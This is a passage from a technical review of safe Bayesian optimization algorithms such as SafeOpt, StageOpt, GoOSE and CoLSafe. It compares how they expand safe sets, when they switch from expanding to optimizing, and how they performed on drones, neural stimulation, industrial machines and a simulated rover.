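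Across the test users, GP-UCB made its first unsafe recommendation much sooner than SafeOpt and Safe-UCB. When the researchers let it continue after a mistake, it covered practically the whole reachable set, but its recommendations had a lower average rating and varied more. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB made unsafe recommendations very rarely, and some such errors are to be expected when a simple linear model predicts human taste.

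The rat data covered 351 stimulations with 126 electrode configurations. Four numbers gave the positions of each configuration's positive and negative electrodes. The aim was to maximize activity in the lower limb muscles, and a configuration was safe if the response stayed above a threshold. GP-UCB again quickly fell below the threshold, and its average response was clearly worse than those of SafeOpt and Safe-UCB.

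Both tests support restricting trials to the safe set. They are much weaker evidence for SafeOpt's way of choosing within it, since Safe-UCB did about as well. One reason Safe-UCB kept up is that a single function was both the objective and the safety function, which makes it harder for Safe-UCB to get stuck. Another is that the tests allowed many trials for few candidates, so even an inefficient rule could try most of them. MovieLens-100k contains 100,000 ratings, or about 106 per user, so a typical user had rated far fewer films than the 300 trials allowed. The rat data had only 126 configurations.

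The rat test also had an advantage over a real treatment because the researchers fitted the kernel to recorded stimulations. A doctor with a new patient would have to choose the kernel before seeing most of the data.

### Several functions, one width

With a single function, all interval widths are in the same units, so SafeOpt can compare them directly. SafeOpt-MC has to compare an objective with one or more safety functions. Berkenkamp and colleagues treat them all as one larger function h(x, i), where i = 0 gives the objective and i = 1, 2, … give the safety functions. A point's score is the width of its widest interval over all i. For one safety function, *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) writes the score as max(2βσ_f, 2βσ_g).

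With this device, the original proof applies almost unchanged. The sample bound has the same form, except that γ must now account for all the measurements from t trials. With q safety functions, each trial gives q + 1 measurements.

SafeOpt-MC changes the definition of an expander slightly. It certifies a new point only if the point passes the Lipschitz test for every safety function, but a safe point counts as an expander if it could help a new point pass the test for just one. This is because the evidence for different safety functions can come from different neighbours. One may show that a new setting respects the limit on angular velocity, while another shows that it respects the limit on tracking error.

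The quadrotor had two such limits when it followed a circle of radius 1 metre at 1 metre per second. Its average tracking error had to stay within 0.2 metres, and the earlier limit on angular velocity still applied. SafeOpt-MC improved the tracking without an unsafe flight. The researchers then used the same data to certify settings for slightly faster circles, and repeated this up to 1.8 metres per second.

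Without some adjustment, the rule in such a problem compares metres with radians per second, so the choice of units can determine the next trial. In the seven-point example, suppose the engineer records safety in a unit ten times as large, so that all the safety values and L become ten times smaller. The expanders and potential maximizers stay the same, because both sides of every comparison shrink by the same factor. But the safety widths at points 1 and 4 fall from 1.2 and 1.0 to 0.12 and 0.10. The scores now all come from the objective widths, which are 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 for points 1 to 4.

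SafeOpt-MC now starts with point 2. If each trial is precise and gives little information about neighbouring points, it then tries points 3, 1 and 4. The trial that certifies point 5 therefore comes fourth instead of second, although nothing about the machine has changed. SafeOpt-MC tries point 1 because the objective value there is uncertain, even though that value is already known to be too low to matter. The rule picks the listed point with the widest interval without checking whether that interval relates to the reason the point is listed.

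The change of unit also affects what the theorem guarantees, because the same ε applies to every function. With an ε of 0.05, point 5 is reachable in the original unit, since 1.1 − 0.05 − 1 is positive, but not in the larger unit, since 0.11 − 0.05 − 0.1 is negative. The theorem still holds, but f⋆ is now only the best value within the seed, so a search that never finds point 5 would satisfy the guarantee.

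### Does rescaling solve the problem?

Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest two remedies. The user can rescale the data before the search, or the algorithm can divide each width by a measure of how much that function is expected to vary under the GP. The documentation for SafeOpt's Python library describes an automatic setting for the second remedy.

Both the paper and the documentation refer to dividing by the kernel's variance, but the divisor has to be the standard deviation, its square root, for the units to cancel. If the GP's starting standard deviation is 1 for the objective and 0.1 for safety, a safety width of 0.12 divided by 0.1 gives 1.2, the same as in the original unit. Dividing by the variance of 0.01 would give 12, and safety would dominate the choice instead of the objective.

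With the right divisor, a change of units no longer affects the order of the trials. The library also lets the user set a tolerance for each function and doesn't try to expand from points whose intervals are narrower than that. The scaling doesn't apply to these tolerances, so each has to be in its function's own units.

The comparison now depends on the starting standard deviations, which the user chooses before the search and may misjudge. In the flights with the second controller, the researchers expected to improve performance by about 20% and set the objective's standard deviation to match. They set the standard deviation for the angular velocity limit to 0.25. The safety value was 0.5 minus the highest angular velocity. Because the drone could hardly perform the manoeuvre below 0.4 radians per second, this value was usually less than 0.1. After rescaling, an objective interval as wide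 as the whole expected improvement would score 1, but a safety interval from the threshold to the top of the usual range would score only 0.4, even though it leaves almost everything that matters about safety uncertain.

A better guess would correct this imbalance, but dividing widths by a constant can't make them measure usefulness. The importance of uncertainty about safety depends on how promising the region beyond is, so a narrow interval can matter more than a wide one. In their StageOpt paper, Sui and colleagues avoid comparing the objective with safety by expanding and optimizing in separate stages, which they recommend for quantities as different as temperature and gripping force. The expansion stage still uses width to choose among safety functions and among expanders, regardless of whether the expanders lead to good or bad regions. In the original seven-point example, the two functions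 already have similar scales, but the search still goes to point 1 because its interval is the widest.

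## How is it decided which points can expand the safe set?

The definition of an expander controls how many of SafeOpt's trials go to the boundary of the safe set. A loose definition includes many points whose measurement would not certify any new points as safe, while a strict one can leave SafeOpt with no expanders before it has found all the safe points.

SafeOpt's Lipschitz test, u_g(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0 for some uncertified point x′, uses only the confidence intervals, the constant L and a measure of distance. Checking a pair of points takes one multiplication and one subtraction. Choosing L is the hard part. In the seven-point example, L = 1 made points 1 and 4 the only expanders. With L = 0.5, all four seed points pass, because the upper bounds at points 2 and 3 are high enough to certify a point two units away. With L = 1.4, no point passes, because the highest upper bound is 1.3 and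 every uncertified point is at least one unit away. SafeOpt would never try point 4 and would end at point 3, as Safe-UCB does. The theorem would still hold, since point 5 is outside the reachable safe set when L is 1.4.

### What happens when L is wrong

Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, tested both kinds of error on the safety function

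g(x) = e^(−x) + 0.05.

This function is safe everywhere. It rises steeply to the left of 0 and falls towards 0.05 on the right, where it gets close to the threshold. The search started at x = 0 with 500 candidate points, and its only task was to expand the safe set. It certified points using the GP's own lower bounds, so L affected only the list of expanders, and a wrong L could waste trials but could not make them unsafe.

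An efficient search would certify the left side quickly and then work along the boundary on the right. When L was too small, almost every point counted as an expander, and the search spent extra trials on the left, where they were unlikely to certify anything. When L was too large, there could be no expanders left as soon as the GP's mean on the right came close to the threshold.

No single constant L suits this function, because its slope varies so much. At x = −2 the slope is about 7.4, so L must be at least 7.4 if the search range includes that point. At x = 3 the slope is only 0.05 and g is about 0.10. Even a perfect measurement there could certify only points within 0.10/7.4, or about 0.014.

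The same paper compared the definitions on 100 random functions of two settings, with 100 trials on each. The results for L = 0 and L = 1 were indistinguishable. Every safe point is an expander when L is 0, so a value of 1 must have excluded almost no safe points. Larger values changed the speed of expansion considerably, but none did better than the paper's own rule, ISE, which doesn't use a list of expanders. A test based on the GP instead of L expanded the safe set about as fast as ISE.

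### Using the GP instead of a Lipschitz constant

That test comes from Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*. For a safe point x, the algorithm adds an imaginary, noise-free measurement equal to the upper bound at x. It refits the GP and checks whether any uncertified point now has a lower bound above the threshold. So x is an expander if

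l_g(x′ | g(x) = u_g(x)) ≥ 0 for some x′ outside the safe set,

where the bar means "after adding the imaginary measurement".

With a single added measurement, the GP formulas reduce this condition to

μ(x′) + βσ(x′)·(ρ − √(1 − ρ²)) ≥ 0.

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation before the imaginary trial, and ρ is the correlation between the model's errors at x and x′. The imaginary result raises the mean at x′ by βρσ(x′) and multiplies the standard deviation there by √(1 − ρ²).

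The farther neighbour in the earlier GP example had a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so with β = 2 its lower bound is −0.4. A safe point whose correlation with this neighbour is 0.5 would raise that bound to 0.36, so the point is an expander. A safe point with a correlation of 0.2 would raise the bound only to −0.14, so this neighbour doesn't make that point an expander.

The only information about x′ that the Lipschitz test uses is its distance from x, whereas the GP test also uses what earlier trials showed about x′. The lower the GP's mean at x′, the more strongly x′ must be correlated with x to pass the GP test.

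The GP test also has no separate constant to set, because the kernel already describes how fast the function can change. Berkenkamp and colleagues consider a kernel more intuitive to specify than a Lipschitz constant L. Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, find a limit on L more intuitive than the limit on the function's norm that a GP needs for a valid β. These views don't really conflict, since the original SafeOpt needs both limits and dropping L removes only one of the two difficult choices.

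Full expansion is difficult to prove with the GP test. Bottero and colleagues explain that it is hard to analyse how a GP will generalize from noisy measurements, so any definition of complete exploration tends to depend on the particular run.

The test also accounts for only one future trial. Suppose two safe points each have a correlation of 0.2 with the neighbour above, and their errors are independent. Neither point passes the test alone, but imaginary measurements at both would raise the neighbour's lower bound to 0.13. If neither is a potential maximizer or qualifies as an expander for another reason, SafeOpt will never try them, and the neighbour may stay uncertified.

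In 2026, *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* still defined expanders as safe points that would enlarge the safe set if the algorithm added them to the GP.

### The quadrotor tests

The quadrotor flights described earlier used the GP version. In the first experiment, the grid contained 10,000 pairs of gains, and each flight lasted five seconds. The researchers set the kernel's length scale, the distance over which values change substantially, to 0.05 for both gains. That is about seven grid steps, so each flight was informative only about fairly similar gains.

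Setting the safety threshold equal to the performance of the starting pair would have left the algorithm no margin for uncertainty, so it could not have certified any neighbouring pair as safe. An ordinary Bayesian optimizer would have begun at the far corner of the grid, where the GP was most uncertain, and the drone would have become unstable.

The flights show that the GP test can guide a search on a real machine without a Lipschitz constant. The researchers did not also fly the drone with the Lipschitz test, so the flights don't show whether the GP test needs fewer trials.

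### What the GP test costs to compute

The number of operations needed to refit a GP from scratch grows with the cube of the number of trials. For each safe point, a direct implementation of the GP test refits the GP and then checks the uncertified points.

Berkenkamp and colleagues found a way to test fewer points for expansion. SafeOpt needs only the point with the widest interval on its two lists, so it can ignore safe points with narrower intervals than the widest potential maximizer. It tests the remaining points in order of decreasing width and stops at the first expander. In the seven-point example, the widest potential maximizer has a score of 0.7. The algorithm would start with point 1, whose score is 1.2, and if that point passed, it would not need to test point 4. This shortcut doesn't change which point SafeOpt tries. It saves the least computation when expansion is nearly complete,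 because the algorithm may then test many wide points without finding an expander.

The reduced formula above could also replace the refits, but an algorithm would still have to compare many pairs of points, and the number of pairs depends on the size of the grid. With 100 values per setting, two settings give 10,000 points, three give a million and four give 100 million. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* describes SafeOpt as difficult to apply to more than three settings because of the grid's size.

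### Particle swarms and one-dimensional lines

In 2017, Duivenvoorden and colleagues replaced the grid with particle swarms. A swarm is a group of candidate points that move through the continuous range of settings, drawn towards the best positions found so far. These movements use only the GP model, so they need no trials on the machine. The method keeps SafeOpt's confidence intervals but changes how it selects points. Zagorowska, König and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation*, note that the swarm needs adjustments to work well. The method is not guaranteed to expand the safe set fully, and Baumann and colleagues say that it has no safety guarantee either.

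The one-dimensional approach, called LineBO, searches along a line through the best point found so far, then draws another line through the new best point. Each line can run in a random direction, vary one setting at a time, or follow an estimate of the steepest improvement. The safe version, SafeLineBO, runs SafeOpt on each line, where a fine grid takes little compute. All the lines share one GP, so trials on earlier lines still help.

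SafeOpt's guarantee makes the search on each line safe, but it doesn't extend to the whole region. If the safe set is convex, the straight line from any safe point to the best one is safe. If it is U-shaped, with the starting point in one arm and the optimum in the other, the line between them crosses unsafe settings. SafeOpt can follow the bend, but SafeLineBO sometimes can't.

Random lines can also be slow to find the global optimum. For a search without safety limits, the researchers proved that after K lines the remaining gap is at most of the order

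((1/K) ln(1/δ))^(2/(m − 1)),

plus an error from the limited accuracy on each line. Here m is the number of independent directions in which the objective varies. If m is 5, halving this bound takes four times as many lines. If m is 41, it takes about a million times as many. The method converges much faster once it is near an optimum, so the bound matters most when the start is in the wrong region.

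The researchers tested SafeLineBO on artificial functions with 2 to 10 settings. It had lower simple regret than SafeOpt on the function with two settings, the only one on which they could run SafeOpt. On the functions with more settings, it had lower simple regret than the particle-swarm version of SafeOpt. They averaged each result over 100 runs, but performance depended strongly on the starting point.

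The researchers also tuned the Swiss Free Electron Laser, which produces X-ray pulses, by adjusting between 5 and 40 settings. After 600 trials, or about 15 minutes, the pulse energy was higher than with the operators' previous setting. In a direct comparison, the safe version kept the pulse energy above its lower limit. The monitors for lost electrons were unavailable, so the test did not cover the danger of electron loss. The paper shows only one run with all 40 settings.

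### Searching a continuous range

Zagorowska, Balta and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient sample selection for safe learning*, kept SafeOpt's definitions but removed the grid. Their algorithm solves one optimization problem to find the potential maximizer with the widest interval, and another to find the widest expander. The search for an expander covers pairs of points, with x inside the safe set and x′ outside it. It maximizes

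w(x) − η·max(0, −l_g(x′ | g(x) = u_g(x))).

The first term is the width at x. The second is a penalty, weighted by η, for the amount by which the imaginary measurement at x fails to certify x′. The penalty is needed because there may be no expanders, and many solvers can't detect that a problem has no solution. If the best pair still fails the test, the algorithm tries the potential maximizer instead.

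The researchers solved these problems with pattern search. This method checks points around its current position, takes larger steps after an improvement and smaller ones after a failure, and stops when the steps become small enough.

In a simulation of a motor drive with three gains, the continuous version took 17 seconds and reached a cost of 3.4, where lower is better. A coarse grid of 2,500 points, with about 14 values per gain, took 56 seconds and reached 4.3. The comparison used the best-performing pattern-search settings, and other settings gave costs as high as 8.2.

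The 2023 paper tested the method on an industrial positioning stage, a machine that moves a platform with sub-micrometre precision. The researchers tuned four gains, with limits on the average position error and on vibration. They compared the continuous version with grid SafeOpt, the manufacturer's automatic tuner and GoOSE, a rule that mainly tries potential optimizers and makes limited use of expanders.

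| Method | Trials | Run time (minutes) | Average position error (scaled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid SafeOpt | 50 | 253 | 136.7 |
| Continuous SafeOpt | 100 | 37 | 23.3 |
| GoOSE | 100 | 18 | 31.7 |
| Automatic tuner | – | 2 | 52.6 |

The researchers stopped grid SafeOpt halfway because choosing a single point had begun to take 20 minutes. In both versions of SafeOpt, the search for expanders took most of the computing time. They describe the grid version as repeating the GP calculation for every safe point, so the 2015 shortcut might have reduced the 253 minutes considerably.

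Continuous SafeOpt ended with an error 26% lower than GoOSE's. Zagorowska and colleagues attribute this to the use of expanders to explore a wider range of gains. The table lists one tuned controller per method, with the error averaged over ten positions of the stage, so it shows little about how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the tuning.

The continuous version keeps SafeOpt's safe set, so it is safe under the same assumptions. It is not guaranteed to expand the set fully, because pattern search looks near its starting point and can miss an expander elsewhere. To find good starting points, the 2023 paper sampled the range of settings and paired each safe sample with the nearest uncertified one. In simulation, this cut the time for an expander search from 10 seconds to less than 0.1 seconds.

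A large safe set is not evidence of a good final setting. The final safe set covered anywhere from 0.3% to 76% of the range, depending on how many points the algorithm sampled and how it sampled them, yet most runs reached a cost of about 5.7. The run with the largest safe set had the worst cost, 20, because it stopped after two rounds.

### A cheaper model

Removing the grid doesn't change the cost of the GP itself, which also grows with the number of trials. Baumann and colleagues replaced the GP in their algorithm, CoLSafe, and kept the Lipschitz test for expanders. CoLSafe estimates the value at a point by taking a weighted average of results within a distance λ. Its confidence interval extends on each side by

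Lλ + a noise term that shrinks as nearby results accumulate.

The first part allows for the function changing between the point and its neighbours, so more data can't remove it.

CoLSafe is proven to be safe and to find a near-optimal point in its reachable safe set after finitely many trials. But that set can be much smaller than SafeOpt's. In the simulation, L was 1.75 and λ was 0.5, so the interval always extended at least 0.875 on each side. The theorem relies on a point to certify others only if its true safety value is more than 1.75, twice that distance, above the threshold. A smaller λ relaxes this requirement but makes the search take more trials.

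In simulated tuning of a robot arm with two settings, CoLSafe's safe set grew faster at first but had stopped growing by trial 60. SafeOpt's kept growing and eventually became larger. On a laptop, SafeOpt took about an hour to choose the point for the last of the 410 trials, while CoLSafe took 12.3 seconds. On the real arm, with three settings, CoLSafe improved performance faster than SafeOpt and caused no failures. The researchers caution that the difference in exploration speed depends on the kernels and other parameters they chose.

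Whether savings in computing time matter depends on how long a trial takes. On the positioning stage, each measurement lasted 1.2 seconds, so 100 of them took two of the 37 minutes. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) describes slower trials in human neural stimulation, where applying one set of parameters takes one to two minutes. Most of the methods it compared needed about 10 seconds to choose the next set, and the researchers considered the differences in computing time marginal. For trials that slow, or for 30 drone flights on a two-dimensional grid, it makes more sense to choose an expander test for the trials it saves than for its speed.

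## Does it pay to finish expanding before optimizing?

In each round, SafeOpt chooses whether to expand the safe set or optimize. StageOpt, which Sui and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses its first trials only to expand the safe set, then runs an ordinary optimizer inside it.

### The two stages

StageOpt builds the safe set and the list of expanders in the same way as SafeOpt. With one safety function, each trial in stage one goes to

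xₜ = the expander with the largest u_g(x) − l_g(x).

With several safety functions, StageOpt picks the expander with the widest interval for any of them, regardless of the objective. Stage one ends when every expander's safety interval is narrower than the tolerance ε, or after a preset number of trials. Stage two runs GP-UCB, trying the point in the safe set with the highest upper bound on the objective. This is Safe-UCB started from a larger safe set. The set can still grow during stage two, but only as a side effect of optimizing.

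In the seven-point example, the expanders are points 1 and 4, with safety widths of 1.2 and 1.0. If each trial is precise, StageOpt tries point 1, then point 4, which certifies point 5 as safe. The third trial goes to point 5, either because it might certify point 6 or because stage one is over and point 5 has the highest upper bound on the objective. SafeOpt made the same three trials, including the wasted one at point 1. GoOSE is designed to avoid this kind of waste, where the safe set expands into regions that can't contain the optimum.

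If the engineer records safety in a unit ten times as large, SafeOpt needs four trials to certify point 5, because the objective widths largely determine its scores. StageOpt still chooses points in the same order, because it compares the new safety widths of 0.12 and 0.10 only with each other.

### What the theorems guarantee

Each stage has its own theorem. Under the stage-one theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe, and after at most t* trials the safe set contains every point reachable with tolerance ε. The limit t* comes from the same formula as SafeOpt's, t*/(β²γ) ≥ C(N + 1)/ε², except that γ covers only the safety measurements.

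For stage two, let ζ be the accuracy the user wants for the objective, and take β and γ from the objective's GP. Stage two needs Y trials, where Y is the smallest number that satisfies

4√2 · β√(γ/Y) ≤ ζ.

The left side is an upper limit on the average regret of those trials, measured against the best point in the safe set. At least one trial must be as good as the average, so the search has tried a point within ζ of the best. The theorem doesn't identify that point, and with noisy measurements the highest reading may come from a different point.

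Rearranging the second condition gives Y/(β²γ) ≥ 32/ζ². The factor N + 1 is gone because the search no longer has to re-narrow its intervals after each expansion. With a noise standard deviation of 0.05, C is about 1.3, so for 300 reachable points C(N + 1) is about 400. If the tolerances, β and γ are the same in both stages, the bound for expanding is more than 12 times the bound for optimizing.

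We can't tell from the theorems whether StageOpt is faster than SafeOpt. SafeOpt's bound has a larger γ but covers the whole search, whereas StageOpt's bound covers only stage one, so we have to add the trials of stage two.

### Different measurements in each stage

Stage one ignores the objective, so it can run without measuring it. Sui and colleagues give the example of a clinical trial in which doctors first ask a patient only whether each stimulation is comfortable, and measure its benefit later. Delaying the measurement makes sense when the benefit is slow or tiring to measure. If every test reveals both safety and the objective anyway, recording both is better, as the published algorithm does, because stage two then starts with some knowledge of the objective.

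Stage two can also use a different kind of feedback. Patients often find it easier to say which of two treatments was better than to give each a score. Sui and colleagues model such a preference as a random answer whose probability depends on the difference in the objective:

probability of preferring x to x′ = 1 / (1 + e^(f(x′) − f(x))).

In this version of StageOpt, the patient compares each treatment with the previous one. A utility difference of 1 gives the better treatment a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Safety must still be measured numerically, because the guarantee depends on it. If the patient can try several treatments in a round, an algorithm designed to learn from comparisons among them can replace GP-UCB in stage two without changing stage one.

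### Tests against SafeOpt

Sui and colleagues compared StageOpt with SafeOpt on random functions over a 25 by 25 grid. For each type of problem, they drew 30 combinations of objective and safety functions and started from 10 random safe seeds on each. Every search had 100 trials. StageOpt switched to stage two when the safe set had not grown for 10 trials, or at trial 80 at the latest.

StageOpt and SafeOpt performed similarly with one safety function. The researchers also tested three safety functions, and one safety function with preference feedback. Across these tests, StageOpt's safe set grew at least as fast as SafeOpt's, and StageOpt reached a good objective value sooner. They saw similar behaviour with two other standard optimizers in stage two, and they attribute this to StageOpt usually finding the reachable set quickly.

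The safety functions in these tests had a tenth of the objective's amplitude, so a rule that compares raw confidence-interval widths would tend to pick potential maximizers over expanders until uncertainty about the objective had shrunk. If SafeOpt ran without rescaling, some of its disadvantage came from the choice of units. The effect was probably small at first, since Sui and colleagues report that both safe sets grew similarly over the first 40 trials.

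Some of StageOpt's advantage may also come from GP-UCB. Among the potential maximizers, SafeOpt tries the point with the widest interval, while GP-UCB tries the one with the highest upper bound. In the seven-point example, SafeOpt chooses point 2 over point 3, and GP-UCB chooses point 3. Sui and colleagues credit the upper-bound criterion for StageOpt's better choices. They scored each search by the best value it had tried so far, which favours trying promising points over uncertain ones. A version of SafeOpt that chose among its potential maximizers by upper bound might have performed closer to StageOpt without separate stages.

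*Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compared particle-swarm versions of the two algorithms. On artificial functions with 2, 6 and 10 settings, the staged version had lower simple regret, averaged over 100 runs. The researchers then tuned six gains of an electric motor, with five runs of 100 trials for each method. The starting controller scored 11.7 for speed tracking. The best controller from the staged version scored 23.7, and the best from the SafeOpt version scored 21.4. Comparing the best of five runs gives only weak evidence for a difference that small.

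The staged version also broke the limits on the motor more often, 61 times versus 39. Most of these violations were of the limits on tracking quality, which the researchers call soft, rather than the limit on control energy that protected the hardware. Wang and colleagues say violations happen mainly during expansion, when the search deliberately tests the edge of the safe set.

### A patient with a spinal cord injury

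Sui and colleagues also used StageOpt to treat one tetraplegic patient, whose spinal cord injury affected the arms and legs. They wanted to find patterns of electrical stimulation that helped the patient grip. A 32-channel implant delivered the stimulation, and a bad pattern could cause pain or set back the rehabilitation. In 564 trials over 10 weeks, StageOpt chose each electrode pattern using preference feedback, and the researchers searched a narrow range of frequencies and amplitudes exhaustively.

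StageOpt tried no unsafe patterns. The physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials. After about 400 trials, a curve fitted to the results rose above the best pattern the physicians had chosen themselves.

The case shows that a two-stage search is feasible with a real patient and can find patterns that specialists had not, but it can't show that StageOpt caused the improvement. The patient may have recovered or become better at the task over the 10 weeks, which would raise the later results whatever rule chose the patterns. The algorithm assumes that the patient's response doesn't change, which Sui and colleagues name as a limitation. The study also had no comparison patient whose patterns were chosen by SafeOpt or by physicians. The safety record isn't conclusive either, because 564 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of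 up to about 0.5% per trial, even if the trials were independent and equally risky.

However, if the trials were evenly spread, StageOpt finished expanding the safe region only between the sixth and eighth weeks, so most of the treatment had passed before its choices beat the physicians'.

### The cost of switching late or early

To see why the timing of the switch matters, suppose that a search has 100 trials and that full expansion takes the first 60, with an average regret of 1 per trial. The search then takes 20 trials to find the best certified point, falling short of it by 0.5 on average, and stays there for the remaining 20.

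In one case, the safe seed already contains the best reachable point. In the other, stage one, which expands the safe set, doesn't certify the best reachable point as safe until trial 50, and the best point certified by trial 10 is 0.5 worse.

| Best reachable point | Switch after 10 trials | Switch after 60 trials |
|---|---|---|
| In the seed | Found by trial 30; cumulative regret 20 | Found by trial 80; cumulative regret 70 |
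| Far from the seed | Never found; simple regret 0.5; cumulative regret 65 | Found by trial 80; cumulative regret 70 |

When the best point is in the seed set, the late switch wastes 50 trials. With a budget of only 60 trials, it would leave none for optimizing. When the best point is far from the seed set, the early switch never finds it but still has lower cumulative regret after 100 trials. Each further use of the early switch's final setting adds 0.5 to its regret, so after 10 more uses the late switch has the lower total.

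An engineer doesn't know in advance which case applies. If both are equally likely, the early switch has an expected cumulative regret of 42.5 after 100 trials and adds an average of 0.25 for each later use. The late switch has lower expected total regret if the engineer uses the final setting more than 110 times after the search. That much use is likely for an industrial machine, but perhaps not for a patient whose treatment ends with the search.

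StageOpt's tolerance rule tends to switch late from expansion to optimization. With β = 2 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, narrowing an interval to a width of 0.1 takes about 16 trials at the same point. If sampling one of 20 expanders gives little information about the others, narrowing all 20 intervals takes about 320 trials, and halving the tolerance raises that to about 1,280. Bottero and colleagues report that the expansion part of their own rule, when run alone, also keeps sampling near the border after the safe set has stopped growing. It reduces the uncertainty there to very low values before it samples the interior.

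Switching after 10 trials without growth avoids this, but it can be too early. In the seven-point example, about six trials at point 4 certified point 5 when the noise standard deviation was 0.1. If the standard deviation is twice as large, certification takes about 21 trials. The search would switch to GP-UCB before then and stay at point 3, as Safe-UCB did.

### Stopping when more expansion cannot help

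The switching rules so far depend only on safety. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Wachi and Sui (2020) proposed a switching test that also uses the objective. In a Markov decision process, an agent moves from state to state and collects a reward in each. A rover, for example, can reach a certified location only by driving over safe ground. Their algorithm, SNO-MDP, follows StageOpt in expanding the safe region first and collecting reward afterwards. Wachi and Sui found that waiting for the safety intervals to converge often took a great many actions.

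Their test, ES² (early stopping of exploration of safety), uses the optimistic safe set. This set contains the certified states and all others that could still turn out to be safely reachable, given the upper bounds on safety. ES² computes the best route on an imaginary map where:

- every state in the optimistic safe set is open to the agent;
- the reward in an uncertified state equals its upper bound;
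- the reward in a certified state equals its lower bound.

The map assigns leaving the certified region the highest value the data allow. If the best route from every certified state still stays inside that region, the agent stops exploring whether other states are safe.

In ordinary safe Bayesian optimization, the search can go directly to any certified point, so the same idea gives a simpler test. Stage one can stop when

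u_f(x) ≤ the highest l_f in the safe set, for every uncertified x in the optimistic safe set.

If the intervals are correct, no reachable point outside the safe set can then be better than the best point inside it, so f⋆ is already available and further expansion would not improve the result. In the seven-point example, point 5 has an upper bound of 2.4 and point 3 has a lower bound of only 1.2, so expansion should continue. If the upper bounds at points 5 and 6 were both 1.1, the search could switch to optimizing without any expanding trials.

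The test requires measuring the objective during stage one, so it doesn't combine well with asking a patient only about comfort at first. It also determines only when expansion stops, so until then stage one would still choose the widest expander, point 1.

Wachi and Sui proved that SNO-MDP remains near-optimal with ES². ES² assumes the agent will certify every state that might be safe, so they also proposed a less cautious version, P-ES². It weights the value of entering an uncertified state by the GP's probability that the state is safe. With a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, for instance, that probability is 69%. P-ES² has no guarantee of near-optimality. Neither test affects safety, because the agent visits only certified states.

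The researchers simulated a rover on a 40 by 30 grid of real Martian terrain, where slopes above 25 degrees were unsafe. They generated the rewards at random and compared its total reward with that of a rover that knew the reward and safety functions from the start.

| Method | Share of the fully informed rover's reward |
|---|---|
| Expansion only, ignoring reward | 0.34 |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 |
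| Expanding and collecting reward together | 0.59 |
| SNO-MDP with ES² | 0.78 |
| SNO-MDP with P-ES² | 0.81 |

No method took an unsafe action. SNO-MDP, the two-stage method, earned less total reward than the method that mixed expansion with optimization, and earned more only when it stopped expanding early. Total reward covers the whole episode, so a long first stage lowers it, just as it raises cumulative regret. On a separate set of artificial maps, the mixed method sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it had not expanded the safe set far enough, while SNO-MDP reached the best reward after it switched to optimizing.

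### Switching rules in newer methods

Early stopping has not become standard. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) presents CoLSafe-MDP, which has a stricter condition for ending expansion than StageOpt. The algorithm replaces the GP with the kind of local average that CoLSafe uses. It expands until the safety interval is narrow enough at every certified state, including states that can't certify anything new. When no expanders are left, the agent keeps visiting the most uncertain certified states until the condition holds.

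Those last visits are hard to justify on safety grounds, because a state whose safety value lies between 0.8 and 1.6 is safe anywhere in that range. Murali and colleagues report that the method found nearly three times as many safe states as a GP-based method, in a fraction of the computing time and without a violation, which supports its way of expanding.

Wang and colleagues decide in advance when to switch from expanding to optimizing. Their two-stage method, SafeCtrlBO, expanded for 15 of 150 trials on the function with 2 settings, and for 50 of 200 trials on the functions with 6 and 10 settings. It also skips the search for expanders and instead tries the most uncertain point near the edge of the safe set. On the motor, its best controller scored 28.8, higher than either particle-swarm method, but it also used a different kernel.

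With six settings, 50 trials are far too few to guarantee full expansion. The theorem for SafeCtrlBO requires trials spread over the whole reachable region in a grid-like pattern, and even three cells per setting would take 3⁶ = 729 trials. Switching after a fixed 50 trials therefore means stopping at partial expansion, without checking whether the optimum is already in the safe set.

*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) makes full expansion optional. Its algorithm, SageMPC, normally explores to reach a goal. To explore the whole safe region instead, the user sets the goal to the most uncertain point that might be safely reachable, and repeats this until the remaining uncertainty is below a tolerance.

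## Can expansion be limited to what the optimizer asks for?

StageOpt expands the safe set before it optimizes, so it can certify hundreds of settings that no sensible optimizer would try. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause reversed the order in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), which introduced GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration). An ordinary optimizer first proposes a point, and GoOSE then expands the safe set only as far as it must to find out whether that point is safe.

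GoOSE wraps an existing optimizer, which can be any method that takes past results and a set of allowed points and returns the next point to try. The optimizer doesn't have to account for safety itself. Turchetta and colleagues used GP-UCB, and *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) later tested the same combination against newer rules.

### How GoOSE handles a proposal

GoOSE maintains the usual safe set and also the optimistic safe set, the points that might still prove safely reachable. A point x joins the optimistic set if some point z that is already in it satisfies

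u_g(z) − L·d(x, z) − ε ≥ 0.

GoOSE builds an optimistic set using the Lipschitz test, but with the upper bound on safety, minus the tolerance, in place of the lower bound. It starts from the safe set and repeats the test until no more points join, so the optimistic set can extend many steps beyond the points certified as safe. The optimizer may propose any point in this set.

If the proposal is already certified, the search tries it and passes the result to the optimizer. If not, GoOSE does the following:

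1. It lists the targets, which are the points in the optimistic set that it has not yet certified. A heuristic ranks them by how useful they would be as steps towards the proposal.
2. It finds the highest-ranked target z that a single safe point might certify. A safe point x qualifies if its safety interval is wider than ε and u_g(x) − L·d(x, z) ≥ 0.
3. It measures safety at the qualifying point with the widest interval.
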